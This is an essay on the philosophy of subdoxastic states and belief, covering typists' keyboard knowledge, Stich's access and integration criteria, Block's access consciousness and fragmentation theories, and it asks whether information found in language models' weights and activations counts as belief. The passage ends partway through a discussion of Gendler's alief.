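# Knowledge that general reasoning cannot reach, in minds and in neural networks

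## What does it mean to store information one cannot reason with?

A mind can store information that guides its behavior but that it cannot use in reasoning. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich used the term *subdoxastic* ("below belief") for states that carry information and help produce beliefs but are not themselves beliefs. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly discussed such states in vision, language and skilled movement. The same issue now arises for artificial neural networks, because researchers can read many kinds of information from a network's internal states and want to say whether the network knows or believes it.

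Typing is a familiar human case. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested how much of the keyboard layout practised typists can state. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), a press account from the lead researchers' own institution, 100 students and local residents averaged 72 words a minute with 94 percent accuracy on a short typing test. They then had 80 seconds to write the letters onto a blank keyboard, and on average they put 15 of the 26 in the right place. A news report quoted in The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013) adds that they put 22.3 percent of the letters in the wrong place and left out the rest. The wrong answers are stronger evidence than the gaps that typists can't state the layout, since gaps alone might only mean that people ran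 out of time.

Filling in a blank keyboard diagram under a time limit is a hard memory test, so the researchers also tried easier ones. In one, they highlighted a single key and asked for its letter. People got about 55 percent right on the first try, and just over 65 percent when they were allowed to mime typing on the picture.

Snyder and colleagues found evidence against the possibility that the typists had once learned the layout consciously and then forgotten it, as the standard theory of skill learning would predict. They had 24 skilled QWERTY typists learn the Dvorak layout, which puts the letters elsewhere. After about two hours of using it, the typists could place only 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, and the researchers found no difference between their explicit knowledge of this layout and of QWERTY, which they had used for about twelve years. The group was small, and the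 result may not hold for every generation of typists. Gordon Logan, who supervised the study, recalled typing classes in which one of the first assignments was to memorize the keyboard.

### Effect, report and use in reasoning

Do these typists know where the keys are? The answer depends on which of three things one is asking about.

One test of stored information is whether it changes what its owner does. Here it does, since the typists could not hit six correct keys a second by luck. Another is whether the owner can state the information when asked, which the typists could do for a little over half the letters. The last is whether the owner can use it as a premise in reasoning about any subject that comes up. For example, the bottom row of a QWERTY keyboard contains no vowels. Someone with correct beliefs about where the keys are could work this out with their eyes shut, from the positions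 of seven letters and the knowledge of which letters are vowels. A typist who has the positions only in the form that guides the fingers cannot, or must at least first move the fingers and notice where they go.

The keyboard experiments measured what typists could report about key positions. We can safely infer here that the typists also could not reason from the positions they failed to report, because adults who can reason from a fact can usually state it. In other cases, a person can have one ability without the other. Someone who has memorized a sentence in a language they do not speak can recite it but conclude nothing from it, while a person who has lost their speech may still plan a route home. Ned Block's term *access consciousness* covers information that is available for all three of reasoning, report and the control of action, regardless of what, if anything, it feels like to have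 it.

The gain from miming shows that reasoning is not completely cut off from this knowledge. In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson discusses a pianist who can play "Moon River" but cannot describe how, and relates philosopher Jason Stanley's proposal that such a person may still be able to say "this is the way to play" it. The typist's equivalent would be "the N is here." This is a report of a sort, but the typist learns nothing new from it until the finger has landed.

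Drayson also distinguishes between saying that a person has information and saying that some part of the person has it. A vision scientist may explain how a child sees depth by citing retinal disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes. The child has no concept of retinal disparity and cannot think about it. The scientist can attribute this information to the child's visual system without implying anything about what the child believes. The same choice arises with a neural network, where one can attribute information to the whole model or to a handful of numbers in one layer.

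### Representation, inference and belief

A representation is an internal state that stands for the world being a certain way. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains it, an organism represents that P if it has a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only if P holds, and the subsystem is in that state. The subsystem can fail at this function and enter the state when P is false, so a representation can be wrong.

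Very simple creatures have representations in this sense. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north slopes downward, so bacteria that follow it swim into deeper water, away from the oxygen-rich surface, which is toxic to them. The magnets can be said to represent the direction of safe water, but the bacterium can use this information only to steer. Dretske did not count it as a belief because he held that a believer needs many such systems joined together, some of them acquired by learning. He treated exactly how many systems are needed, and how richly they must be joined, as a question about words.

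An inference is a step from one or more representations to a new one that their contents support. From "garden snails are hermaphrodites" and "that is a garden snail" one may infer that the animal on the wall has both male and female organs. (Engineers also use "inference" for any running of a trained network, which is a different sense of the word.)

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it at the moment. They disagree about what this consists in. Many hold that a believer has a stored representation with the right content, and that it must be usable in any inference it bears on and in working out how to get what one wants. Others think that the internal machinery is incidental and that belief is a pattern of dispositions, such as relying on P when carrying out plans and agreeing to Q once someone has shown that P implies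 Q. Both camps therefore expect believers to be able to reason with what they believe. What the typist has stored about the eleven missing letters doesn't qualify as belief on either account.

### Where a neural network keeps its information

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The *weights* are the numbers that determine what those steps do. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same while the network runs. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, and they change with every input. Very loosely, the weights are like what a person has learned over a lifetime, and the activations are like what is going on in the person's head right now.

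A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the text in a stack of *layers*. At each token position, the model maintains a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and writes to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the stream's contents change across layers. At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than which token is at that position. The layers in between add what they compute, some of it using information from earlier positions in the text. By the final layer, a single fixed matrix can convert the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run through the stack is a *forward pass*. The model uses the scores to pick the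 next token, adds it to the text and runs again.

V4-Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek (2026), has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. It has 61 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each layer takes in a list of 7,168 numbers, and the residual stream, which is four times as wide as usual in this model, holds 28,672 numbers at each position. Only a small fraction of what the weights store can therefore be present in the residual stream at any one point in the text.

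Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 20 cannot use a result that first appears at layer 50. If the model writes the result out as a token, that token enters at the first layer on the next pass, and every layer can use it. This is one reason models often do better when they write out their reasoning step by step before answering, a practice known as *chain of thought*.

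Models can also reason a good deal without writing anything down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time with no chain of thought. This time horizon was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and for frontier models it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the later GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because Astra solves nearly everything in the test suite. The same researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade. So when a current model fails to use something it has stored, a general inability to reason silently is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

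Researchers have two main tools for finding out what a network's activations contain and do. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property of the input or the task from the activations. In a *causal intervention*, researchers change an activation while the network is running and see what changes as a result.

### Stored, active, used

A network can store information in its weights that some questions fail to bring out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club). They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as known if the model correctly answered four questions about it, which varied the wording and asked in both directions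 (where did Oasis first play, and who first played at the Boardwalk?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent of them without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, models recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know.

This test uses only the models' answers, which was the only option for commercial models with private weights. It shows that the information was in the weights and did not reach the answer, but not where it was lost. Some of the missing facts may have appeared in the activations without reaching the answer.

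Information can be present in a model's activations and go unused. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models long sequences of the words visited by a random walk between neighboring squares. The models' activations came to mirror the grid, with the representations of neighboring words moving closer together. The researchers then added a few examples of a simple rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The four open-weight models tested mostly failed, answering about 40 percent correctly on the smallest grid. Some of them passed 75 percent when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

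Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a given context if it plays no causal role in the response to that context, and *flexibly deployable* if it can play such a role in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. Their evidence that the grid was inert is indirect. The models failed at the task, and the activations for the example words encoded the layout less faithfully. *The Objective Decides* (2026) offers a more direct test, using a network trained to predict the next state of a physical system. A probe could read the system's energy from the activations almost perfectly. But when the experimenters changed the activations to encode a different energy, the network's prediction for the next step moved no more than after a matched change in a random direction. The network receives the full state of the system as input, and the state determines the energy, so the information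 had to be present in some form whether or not the network used it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized what they saw. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. This is a good way to find out whether a system uses a piece of information at all.

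Suppose that an experimenter could alter whatever in the typist's brain stores the position of the N key. The typist's finger would miss the key, which is a clear causal effect, but the typist would be no better able to say which letters are on the bottom row. Finding information in a system, or even showing that the system uses it for one task, therefore does not show that the system can reason with it. To show that, a researcher would need to find the system using the same information in tasks that have little in common, including some that played no part in how the system acquired it.

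## What separates a belief from a state that only feeds into beliefs?

People infer many of their beliefs from other beliefs, but this can't go on forever, so some beliefs must come about in another way. Philosophers in Descartes's tradition thought that these starting points were all about the believer's own mind, such as the belief that one seems to see a pig. More recent philosophers have added ordinary perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a pig nearby. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) pointed out that both groups separate all of a person's beliefs, inferred or not, from subdoxastic states, which philosophers had mostly left to psychology.

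Stich thought that the psychologists of his day had ignored this boundary without giving a reason. He wanted to know what criteria people use to draw it, and whether it matches a real division in the mind.

### Three states that are hard to call beliefs

One of Stich's examples is grammar. If you show people a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in their own language, they can sort new ones with impressive consistency, even if they have never studied grammar. They can't say how they do it. Stich supposes that they draw on stored information about the grammar of their language. He assumes for the sake of the example that they store it as separate rules, although he doubts that they do.

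In another example, the vision researcher Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part appeared in front of the rest or behind it. Since the dots were random, neither pattern by itself contained any clue to depth. The visual system must therefore use the disparity between the two eyes' images to produce the impression of depth. The viewer knows only that some dots look nearer than others.

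Stich's remaining example is an experiment by E. H. Hess, who gave men two almost identical photographs of the same face. He had retouched one to enlarge the pupils. The men regularly found the face with larger pupils more attractive, but they couldn't explain why, and most couldn't point to any difference between the pictures.

In each of the three examples, a state that carries information leads to a belief: that a sentence is grammatical, that some dots look closer, or that one face is prettier. Stich expects his readers to agree that the state itself is not a belief.

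### Access and integration

Stich finds two differences between these states and beliefs, the first of which is access. A cooperative adult who believes that p will generally say yes when asked whether p is true. Adults can also say that they believe it, which toddlers often cannot do. Even someone who is paralyzed or would rather keep quiet will usually have a certain conscious experience on hearing the question, which philosophers call having the occurrent belief that p. Nobody has this kind of access to the rules of their grammar, so linguists have to infer them.

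The unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis seem to be an exception. To allow for them, Stich says that people have access to their beliefs unless some mechanism actively blocks it. He accepts that if researchers found such a mechanism at work in one of his examples, we might reclassify that state as a belief. But he thinks we would resist a whole category of beliefs that are by nature closed to consciousness.

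His other mark of belief is inferential integration. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose your language system stores a grammatical rule, r. You read some linguistics and become convinced that if r is true, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You now have both premises in your head, but you will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. A linguist who believes r probably will, even if the linguist is wrong about r. Speakers use the grammatical information they store for understanding sentences, judging whether they are grammatical, and very little else.

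Isolation also limits how a person can enter such a state. You could come to believe that a dot falls slightly further toward the nose on your left retina than on your right because someone you trust told you, or because you read it off an instrument. Almost any belief p could lead you to this one, if you also believed that p implies it. But most likely no belief you could acquire would put your visual system into the state that represents this disparity, which requires the right pattern of light.

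The pupil example is harder than the other two because the men might have noticed the enlarged pupils if someone had told them where to look. This makes the state seem like an ordinary belief that a person holds without thinking about it, such as what their mother's maiden name is, and can report when asked. Stich admits that the intuition that the state is not a belief is weakest here. But he thinks that asking the men about the pupils would prompt them to form a new belief, perhaps with the help of the earlier state, instead of recalling one they already had.

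His evidence for this is what the men could infer before they noticed the pupils. If one of them noticed that the earlobes in the retouched picture were also larger, and already believed that the pupils were larger, he could conclude that several features had been enlarged. He is unlikely to conclude this until he consciously notices the pupils. So in this example we have to distinguish the state from a belief mainly by its lack of integration, because testing what people can report when prompted would not clearly separate the two.

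Stich treats isolation as a matter of degree. He allows that subdoxastic states may have some inferential links to beliefs, since stored grammar leads to beliefs about what someone has said and disparity leads to beliefs about depth. He also allows that beliefs are not perfectly integrated, since people miss many of the consequences of what they believe, and there may be some beliefs that nobody could reach by inference. He thinks beliefs have a vast range of inferential links and subdoxastic states only a narrow one, but he does not say how wide the range must be for a state to count as a belief.

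### Does failing to combine show that a state is isolated?

*La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (Skidelsky 2007) reports a good objection to the Chomsky example from the philosopher Mark Richard, who noted that beliefs can also fail to combine. Someone may believe that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and that Clemens is asleep, without expecting trouble. Twain and Clemens are the same man, but the believer represents him in two ways, so the two beliefs don't combine. Perhaps a stored rule and the belief "if r, then Chomsky is mistaken" fail to combine for the same reason, because the language system may represent the rule in a form that doesn't match the belief. If so, the failure would not help us decide whether the stored rule is a belief.

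In Richard's example, a person who learns that Twain is Clemens can immediately put the premises together, so one failed inference is weak evidence of isolation. Stich's case rests on a range of failures that further information does not repair. Nothing a speaker learns will connect the stored rule to their other beliefs. A linguist might convince the speaker that r is a rule of their language, but the speaker would then be reasoning from a new belief, just as Hess's subjects would be if someone pointed out the pupils.

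Richard also argued that it's too easy for a state to count as promiscuous if any causal route will do. Suppose a subdoxastic state leads to a belief, which then leads to many others. The whole chain could be treated as a single pattern of inference from the subdoxastic state to all of those beliefs. By this standard stored grammar is promiscuous too, since it helps people understand speech, and people can draw conclusions about anything from what they hear. Stich therefore needs to count only the beliefs a state can lead to directly. He says that the disparity state can lead "directly" only to a restricted class of beliefs, but he never explains what makes a route direct.

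### Does perception start from beliefs?

In *Thought* (1973), Gilbert Harman gave an argument that would remove the distinction between beliefs and states that only feed into them. He observed that perceivers work out distance from cues such as texture and the overlapping of surfaces, and that it is natural to call this inference. Traditional philosophers would have agreed, but said that the premises are beliefs about how things look. Harman replied that how things look already depends partly on inference, so the premises must come earlier. He traced them back to the stimulation of the sense organs. A perceiver uses these stimulations the way one uses beliefs in inference, and Harman took this as some reason to say that the perceiver believes them.

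Stich thinks inference may well extend down to the retina. He wants to settle the question by finding out whether the processes there are similar to ordinary reasoning, not by asking which word sounds natural. He rejects only the principle that inference always relates beliefs to beliefs. If psychologists discover inference deep inside the visual system, he says, they have discovered that states other than beliefs can take part in it.

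Stich argues that relabeling the states would not remove the difference between them. If we called retinal states beliefs, we would need a new word for the states that people can report and reason from freely. His dispute with Harman therefore seems to be about more than whether Harman stretches the word "belief" and Stich stretches "inference".

Stich also argues that Harman relies on the distinction without admitting it. If a retinal stimulation is a belief, the obvious candidate for its content is that the retina is being stimulated in a certain way. Harman rejected this because a typical perceiver knows nothing about retinal stimulation, and suggested that the content may be impossible to put into words. Stich's explanation for why perceivers have no beliefs about their retinas is that such beliefs would be very odd, since the perceiver could not access them and they would be largely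 isolated from everything else the perceiver believes. The same would be true of any other content Harman might propose, so the reason for denying that people have beliefs about their retinas is also a reason for denying that the retinal states are beliefs. This seems right to me as a reading of the dispute, and it makes the appeal to inexpressible contents unnecessary, because a state can carry information that we know how to express without its owner believing it.

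Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, reject the premise that Harman and Stich share. They argue that inference is something a thinker does, and that the thinker must in some sense take the premises to support the conclusion. A visual subsystem could meet this condition only if it were a small agent with beliefs. Psychologists would then have to explain how that agent reasons. If they could do that without appealing to further inferences, they could have explained the person's perception the same way from the start. If Ludwig and Munroe are right, Harman's argument fails at an earlier step. Stich's distinction survives and becomes sharper, because subdoxastic states would have no inferential links to beliefs, whereas he allowed them a few.

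### Belief in the service of many ends

Stich describes how beliefs combine with other beliefs, and the philosopher Gareth Evans added that they also combine with desires. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes Evans's example of a rat and a man who both avoid a poisonous food. The food once made the rat sick, and the rat now avoids it. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous, as we casually might, adds nothing to these two facts.

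How the man acts on his belief depends on what else he believes and wants. He may keep the food away from his family, or feed it to them if he wishes them harm. He may eat a little more each day to try to become immune, or eat just enough to make himself ill and get out of an obligation. Evans says the belief is "at the service of" indefinitely many projects. Wright adds that we would start to take seriously the idea that the rat has beliefs if it moved the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from it and slipped some into the experimenter's tea.

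Evans used this test against the idea that speakers have beliefs about the principles that give words their meanings. If you know what a whole sentence means, you can use that knowledge to tell the truth, to lie or to keep quiet. Your supposed knowledge of the underlying principle seems only to produce beliefs about what sentences mean. Wright asks what desire leads a speaker to use the principle this way, and what the speaker would do with it if that desire were different. He finds no answer. Evans concluded that such "tacit knowledge" is a kind of disposition and tied it to the causal structure of the speaker's abilities.

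John Campbell objected that some good knowledge has few uses, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright replies that what matters is whether the behavior that the knowledge explains would change if the person's other beliefs and desires changed, not how many everyday uses the knowledge has. Someone who knows the plot can recite it in an exam, lie about it or keep it from a friend who hasn't finished the book.

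The reply also helps with the typists who can't say where the keys are. Their stored key positions serve many projects in one sense, since people type love letters and tax returns. But the stored position of the N key contributes the same thing to all of them, a finger movement. A typist who wanted to mislead someone about the keyboard's layout could not use the stored position to do it.

### Do beliefs need concepts?

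Evans thought that beliefs are flexible because they have parts that a thinker can recombine. According to his *generality constraint*, anyone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. If you can think that the soup is hot and that the knife is sharp, you can also think that the knife is hot. Evans thought that having concepts consists in this ability to recombine.

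Martin Davies's criterion, as Skidelsky explains it, is that beliefs have conceptual content and subdoxastic states do not. A person cannot believe something without having the concepts it involves, but their visual system can represent disparity whatever concepts they have. The parts of a subdoxastic state might recombine with one another, but nothing guarantees that they will recombine with the parts of the person's thoughts. If a person thinks that a is F and one of their subsystems registers that b is G, the person may still be unable to think that a is G, because they may lack the concept of G. The subsystem may also be unable to register that a is G, because it may hold no information about a.

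Davies thought that conceptual content explains both of Stich's marks, and that neither can stand alone. He gave three reasons for doubting that access is fundamental:

- Some beliefs are unconscious. We can say that a mechanism blocks access to them, but then we need some way to rule out that a similar mechanism blocks access to stored grammar.
- People reason in accordance with rules that they cannot state. Almost everyone can go from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", and many of them could not formulate the general rule.
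- A subdoxastic state might cause a conscious sensation, such as a twinge, whenever it occurred. This would not turn it into a belief.

Skidelsky finds only the problem of unconscious beliefs at all persuasive. A defender of access can reply that the criterion applies to states, not to the rules for moving between them. The twinge is an experience, and experiences differ from beliefs anyway. Davies's remedy was to redefine access as the availability of a content for thought. That availability requires concepts, so the remedy leads back to his criterion.

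His criterion has a serious problem of its own. Many philosophers, including Davies, have held that perceptual experience has nonconceptual content. For example, we can see differences between shades of color for which we have no concepts. If nonconceptual content is enough to make a state subdoxastic, then seeing a sunset is subdoxastic, and Skidelsky points out that hardly anyone would accept this. One could limit the criterion to distinguishing beliefs from information processing and leave experiences out, but she replies that nonconceptual content would then no longer be enough to make a state subdoxastic. She prefers to ask whether a state belongs to the whole person or to one of the person's subsystems, the distinction that Drayson applied to the child who sees depth.

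It is also unclear how much Davies's criterion adds to integration. The disparity system might be able to represent every disparity at every location, and so recombine its own elements freely. We would still not call its states beliefs, because they cannot combine with everything else the person thinks. Stich had already said something close to this.

### When access and integration come apart

In Stich's examples the two marks mostly occur together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Declan Smithies (2019), in a post also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that only access does. He starts from a difference between what rationality requires of beliefs and of subdoxastic states. Someone who believes both p and not-p has made a mistake in reasoning. If a linguist has a wrong theory of English and so rejects a rule that their own language system stores, they have a false belief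 about grammar but are not being inconsistent.

Smithies thinks consciousness explains this difference. On his view, believing that p means being disposed to judge consciously that p when one considers the question. A linguist with the correct theory will judge that r, but this judgment expresses the linguist's belief and merely matches what the language system stores.

Smithies varies the Chomsky example to show that a state's integration does not determine whether it is a belief. Suppose you are disposed to judge that r, and you believe that if r, then Chomsky is mistaken, but you have no disposition to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. This seems irrational. Smithies concludes that your state commits you to the inference and is therefore a belief, even though it is isolated. Now suppose you infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but you are not disposed to judge that r when you consider it. This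 seems irrational too, since you are relying on a premise you would not accept. He concludes that the state behind the inference is not a belief, even though it is integrated.

Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, finds both cases described in too little detail to settle the matter. For the accessible but isolated state, we need to know why you fail to draw the conclusion. Something may be interfering with a state that would otherwise combine with your other beliefs. Malmgren thinks this is the likely explanation of Capgras delusion, which Smithies cites as a real example of such a state. Patients say that an impostor has replaced their spouse, but tend not to connect this idea with their other beliefs. An integrated state can still be interfered with, just as Stich allowed that a mechanism could block access to a belief.

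Alternatively, your mind may have no route from this state to the conclusion. Malmgren doubts that you would then be irrational, because she finds it implausible that rationality demands steps you could not take without rebuilding your mind. She also notes that integration is about what causes what, and that a state could be integrated without being subject to any rational requirement. Smithies therefore needs to explain how integration relates to rational requirements before he can use judgments about rationality to decide between the criteria.

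Malmgren also objects to the idea that belief is only a disposition to judge. She finds it very implausible that someone could believe that p without even the slightest tendency to reconsider in light of evidence, unless something is interfering. This objection seems stronger than the dispute over the two cases because it does not depend on an exotic example. Being ready to affirm p is closer to repeating a slogan than to believing p if the affirmation does not respond to evidence or lead to any conclusions.

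### Availability for reasoning, action and speech

Stich's notion of access included both the ability to report a belief and a conscious experience. Block (1995), in *Confusion about consciousness*, separates the two. He calls experience, or what it is like to be in a state, *phenomenal consciousness*. For a state to be access-conscious, being in it must make a representation of its content poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block takes the reasoning condition from Stich and cites him for the term "inferentially promiscuous". The condition on action resembles Evans's point about projects. Block gives speech the least weight of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

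Block's main illustration is blindsight. After damage to the visual cortex, some people say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can guess correctly whether an X or an O is there. The information influences the guess, but they cannot reason from it until they hear themselves guess and believe what they said. A thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block therefore denies that the information is access-conscious.

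Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to guess without prompting, so that knowledge of what is in the blind area just pops into their thoughts, with no visual experience. He counts the state of this person's visual system as access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. As far as he knows, no such people exist. But if he is right that they could, information can be available for reasoning without any experience of seeing it.

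Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads "poised" as a particular kind of disposition, and Block explains it as being "ready and waiting". In a footnote, Block considers a state that is not access-conscious itself but causes another state, with the same content, that is. To exclude the earlier state, he says that a content must not owe its availability to some further state. Richard raised the same difficulty for Stich, who thought a case of this kind occurred when Hess's subjects noticed the pupils. Block says he will not try to analyze "in virtue of", which leaves a gap, because his superblindsighter's visual state also seems to reach reasoning only by causing a thought.

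Block's definition combines much of what Stich meant by access and integration into a single concept, but it does not explain why they go together, a question Stich left open at the end of his paper. Part of the answer is that a person who can use p as a premise for any purpose can use it to answer someone who asks whether p is true. Block remarks that the condition on speech is not independent of the other two. So integration should bring with it the ability to report, at least in creatures that can talk.

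It is harder to explain why integration should bring conscious experience, or why people should be able to reason so freely with the same things they can report. Davies would say that both depend on concepts. Smithies would say that access makes a state a belief, and that rationality then requires us to integrate it. Stich had only a hunch that the connection was no accident, and said he was not aware of any premises from which he had inferred it.

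## Can a state be isolated from other beliefs and still be a belief?

People often have all the premises they need for a conclusion and don't reach it, which we wouldn't expect if beliefs combined freely with one another. They can't think of a name until someone gives them the first letters, or they believe three things for years without noticing that the three can't all be true. We still say they had these beliefs all along. Anyone who uses Stich's test of integration therefore has to explain why a failure to combine counts against a stored rule of grammar being a belief, but not against a name on the tip of the tongue.

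### Beliefs in separate fragments

David Lewis (1982) gives an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators*. He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel, allowing a margin of 20 degrees in each case. If the street is within 20 degrees of east-west and the railroad is within 20 degrees of the street, then the railroad is within 40 degrees of east-west, so it can't also be within 20 degrees of north-south.

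Lewis explains this by saying that his beliefs were split into overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment included his belief about the street's direction, another included his belief about the railroad's, and both included the belief that they were parallel. He could reason normally within each fragment, but he never reasoned from both at once, so he never believed the contradictory claim that all three beliefs were true. Once he brought the fragments together, he immediately concluded that both the street and the railroad run northeast-southwest.

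Robert Stalnaker gave a similar account in *Inquiry* (1984). As Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2019) report in *Fragmentation and information access*, Stalnaker held that a person can be in several belief states at once and believes whatever follows from at least one of them. Each of the person's actions can be rational, because a coherent picture of the world guides it, even if no single picture guides them all.

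### What is available for which task?

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a model of decision-making. They imagine two people trying to complete a six-letter English word that ends in "mt". One writes "dreamt", while the other leaves the squares blank. Both can spell the word and would use it correctly in an essay, and both would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". A list of what each person knows can't explain why only one of them solves the puzzle. We also need to know what information each can use for which purposes.

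Elga and Rayo represent this with an *access table*, which pairs each situation with the information available in it. The table for the person who is stuck looks like this:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | High probability that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | Low probability that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |

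Each row contains a complete and coherent assignment of probabilities. In any situation, a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities in the row for that situation. Standard decision theory is the special case in which the table has one row.

Elga and Rayo treat belief as a feature of the whole table, so the low probability in the second row doesn't mean that the person doubts that "dreamt" is a word. A person believes something if the table predicts enough of the behavior we normally expect from someone who believes it. This standard is stricter than that of Lewis or Stalnaker, who require only that a belief follow from one fragment.

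A simpler example shows why the rows are needed. Jack can say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, but he can't come up with her name when asked who lives in apartment 23-H. We would expect him to answer both questions if we say he believes that Ogden lives in 23-H, and neither if we say he doesn't. Language models can show the same dependence on the direction of the question.

Elga and Rayo argue that a thinker with limited powers can't avoid all such gaps. Suppose we represent someone's confidence in every sentence by a single function q. Whenever one sentence obviously entails another, a competent reasoner should be at least as confident in the second as in the first. In a long proof from A₁ to Aₙ where every step is obvious, this means q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ), so the reasoner must be at least as confident in the conclusion as in the starting point. Anyone who respects every obvious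 step must therefore respect many entailments that are far from obvious.

Access tables avoid this problem by requiring people to respect an obvious step only when they have the relevant sentences in mind. Elga and Rayo say that this is not the only solution. But the argument suggests that even competent reasoners normally fail to combine some of their beliefs, so a test of integration must allow for such failures.

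### Does a fragment explain anything?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that fragments only redescribe what we wanted to explain. Suppose we say that a belief guides a person's behavior whenever its fragment is active. If "active" just means that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding behavior, we have explained nothing. If we instead find out which conditions bring each belief into use, then those conditions explain the behavior and we no longer need the fragments.

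Norby also doubts that fragments match any divisions psychologists have found in memory. How easily someone recalls a fact depends on how recently and how often they have recalled it, and on which cues are present. The letters "Sal" may help you remember the capital of Oregon. A picture of an octopus may remind you of facts about octopuses but not about spiders, even though you probably use the same memory system for both. Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railroad may likewise have come from a single system but had different cues.

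Elga and Rayo accept that the rows of their tables don't correspond to parts of the mind. They want to describe patterns in what people can do, whatever the mechanism. To keep a table from becoming a mere list of responses, they define the situations as broadly as they can while still predicting the person's behavior. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the tables are trivial, but it means that we can't use an access table to determine whether a state is a belief.

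Elga and Rayo give a table for a brain-damaged patient who can't say how a slot is tilted, or turn a card to match it, but who easily puts the card into the slot. They do the same for tying shoes. Many people can't say whether they loop the lace around their right thumb until they tie the shoe or imagine tying it. Both tables look just like the one for the crossword. But the crossword solver has a belief that fails to come to mind, whereas the patient seems to have no belief about the slot's tilt.

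### How much integration is enough?

In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues that no version of the integration test will limit belief to what people can say or consciously judge. One version requires a belief to combine with all of the person's other beliefs. He points out that you know how to spell "many", "deny", "tiny", "pony" and "puny". It follows that for every vowel there is an English word that ends in that vowel followed by "ny", but you had probably never been able to draw this conclusion. By this version of the test, what you know about spelling these words would not count as belief.

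The other version requires a belief to combine with enough other beliefs. Marley-Payne accepts this, but thinks states we can't put into words may also meet this requirement. His main example is a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final. Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side of the court, then two hard shots to the other side, and won the point with a sharply angled return. He had no time to deliberate, but he drew on what he knew about Nadal, his own abilities and the flight of the ball.

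This shows that skilled action can use information from many sources, but not that the information stored in the skill is available for anything else. Federer could presumably have told a reporter that Nadal is quick, so at least some of the states behind the rally may have been ordinary beliefs that he used very fast. To support Marley-Payne's conclusion, we would need a state that a person can't express but can use for many unrelated purposes.

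### When people act against what they say they believe

The crossword solver fails to use a belief. In other cases, a belief seems to compete with a conflicting state. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, describes visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim. Those who walk to the middle surely believe that it will hold them, but some are terrified. Gendler also describes leaving her wallet at home and borrowing cash from a friend. While telling him that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it so she could put the cash away.

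Gendler argues that she had not forgotten where the wallet was, because she was consciously thinking about its absence as she searched. Lewis's explanation therefore doesn't fit this case well, since the relevant belief was in use and still didn't stop her from searching.

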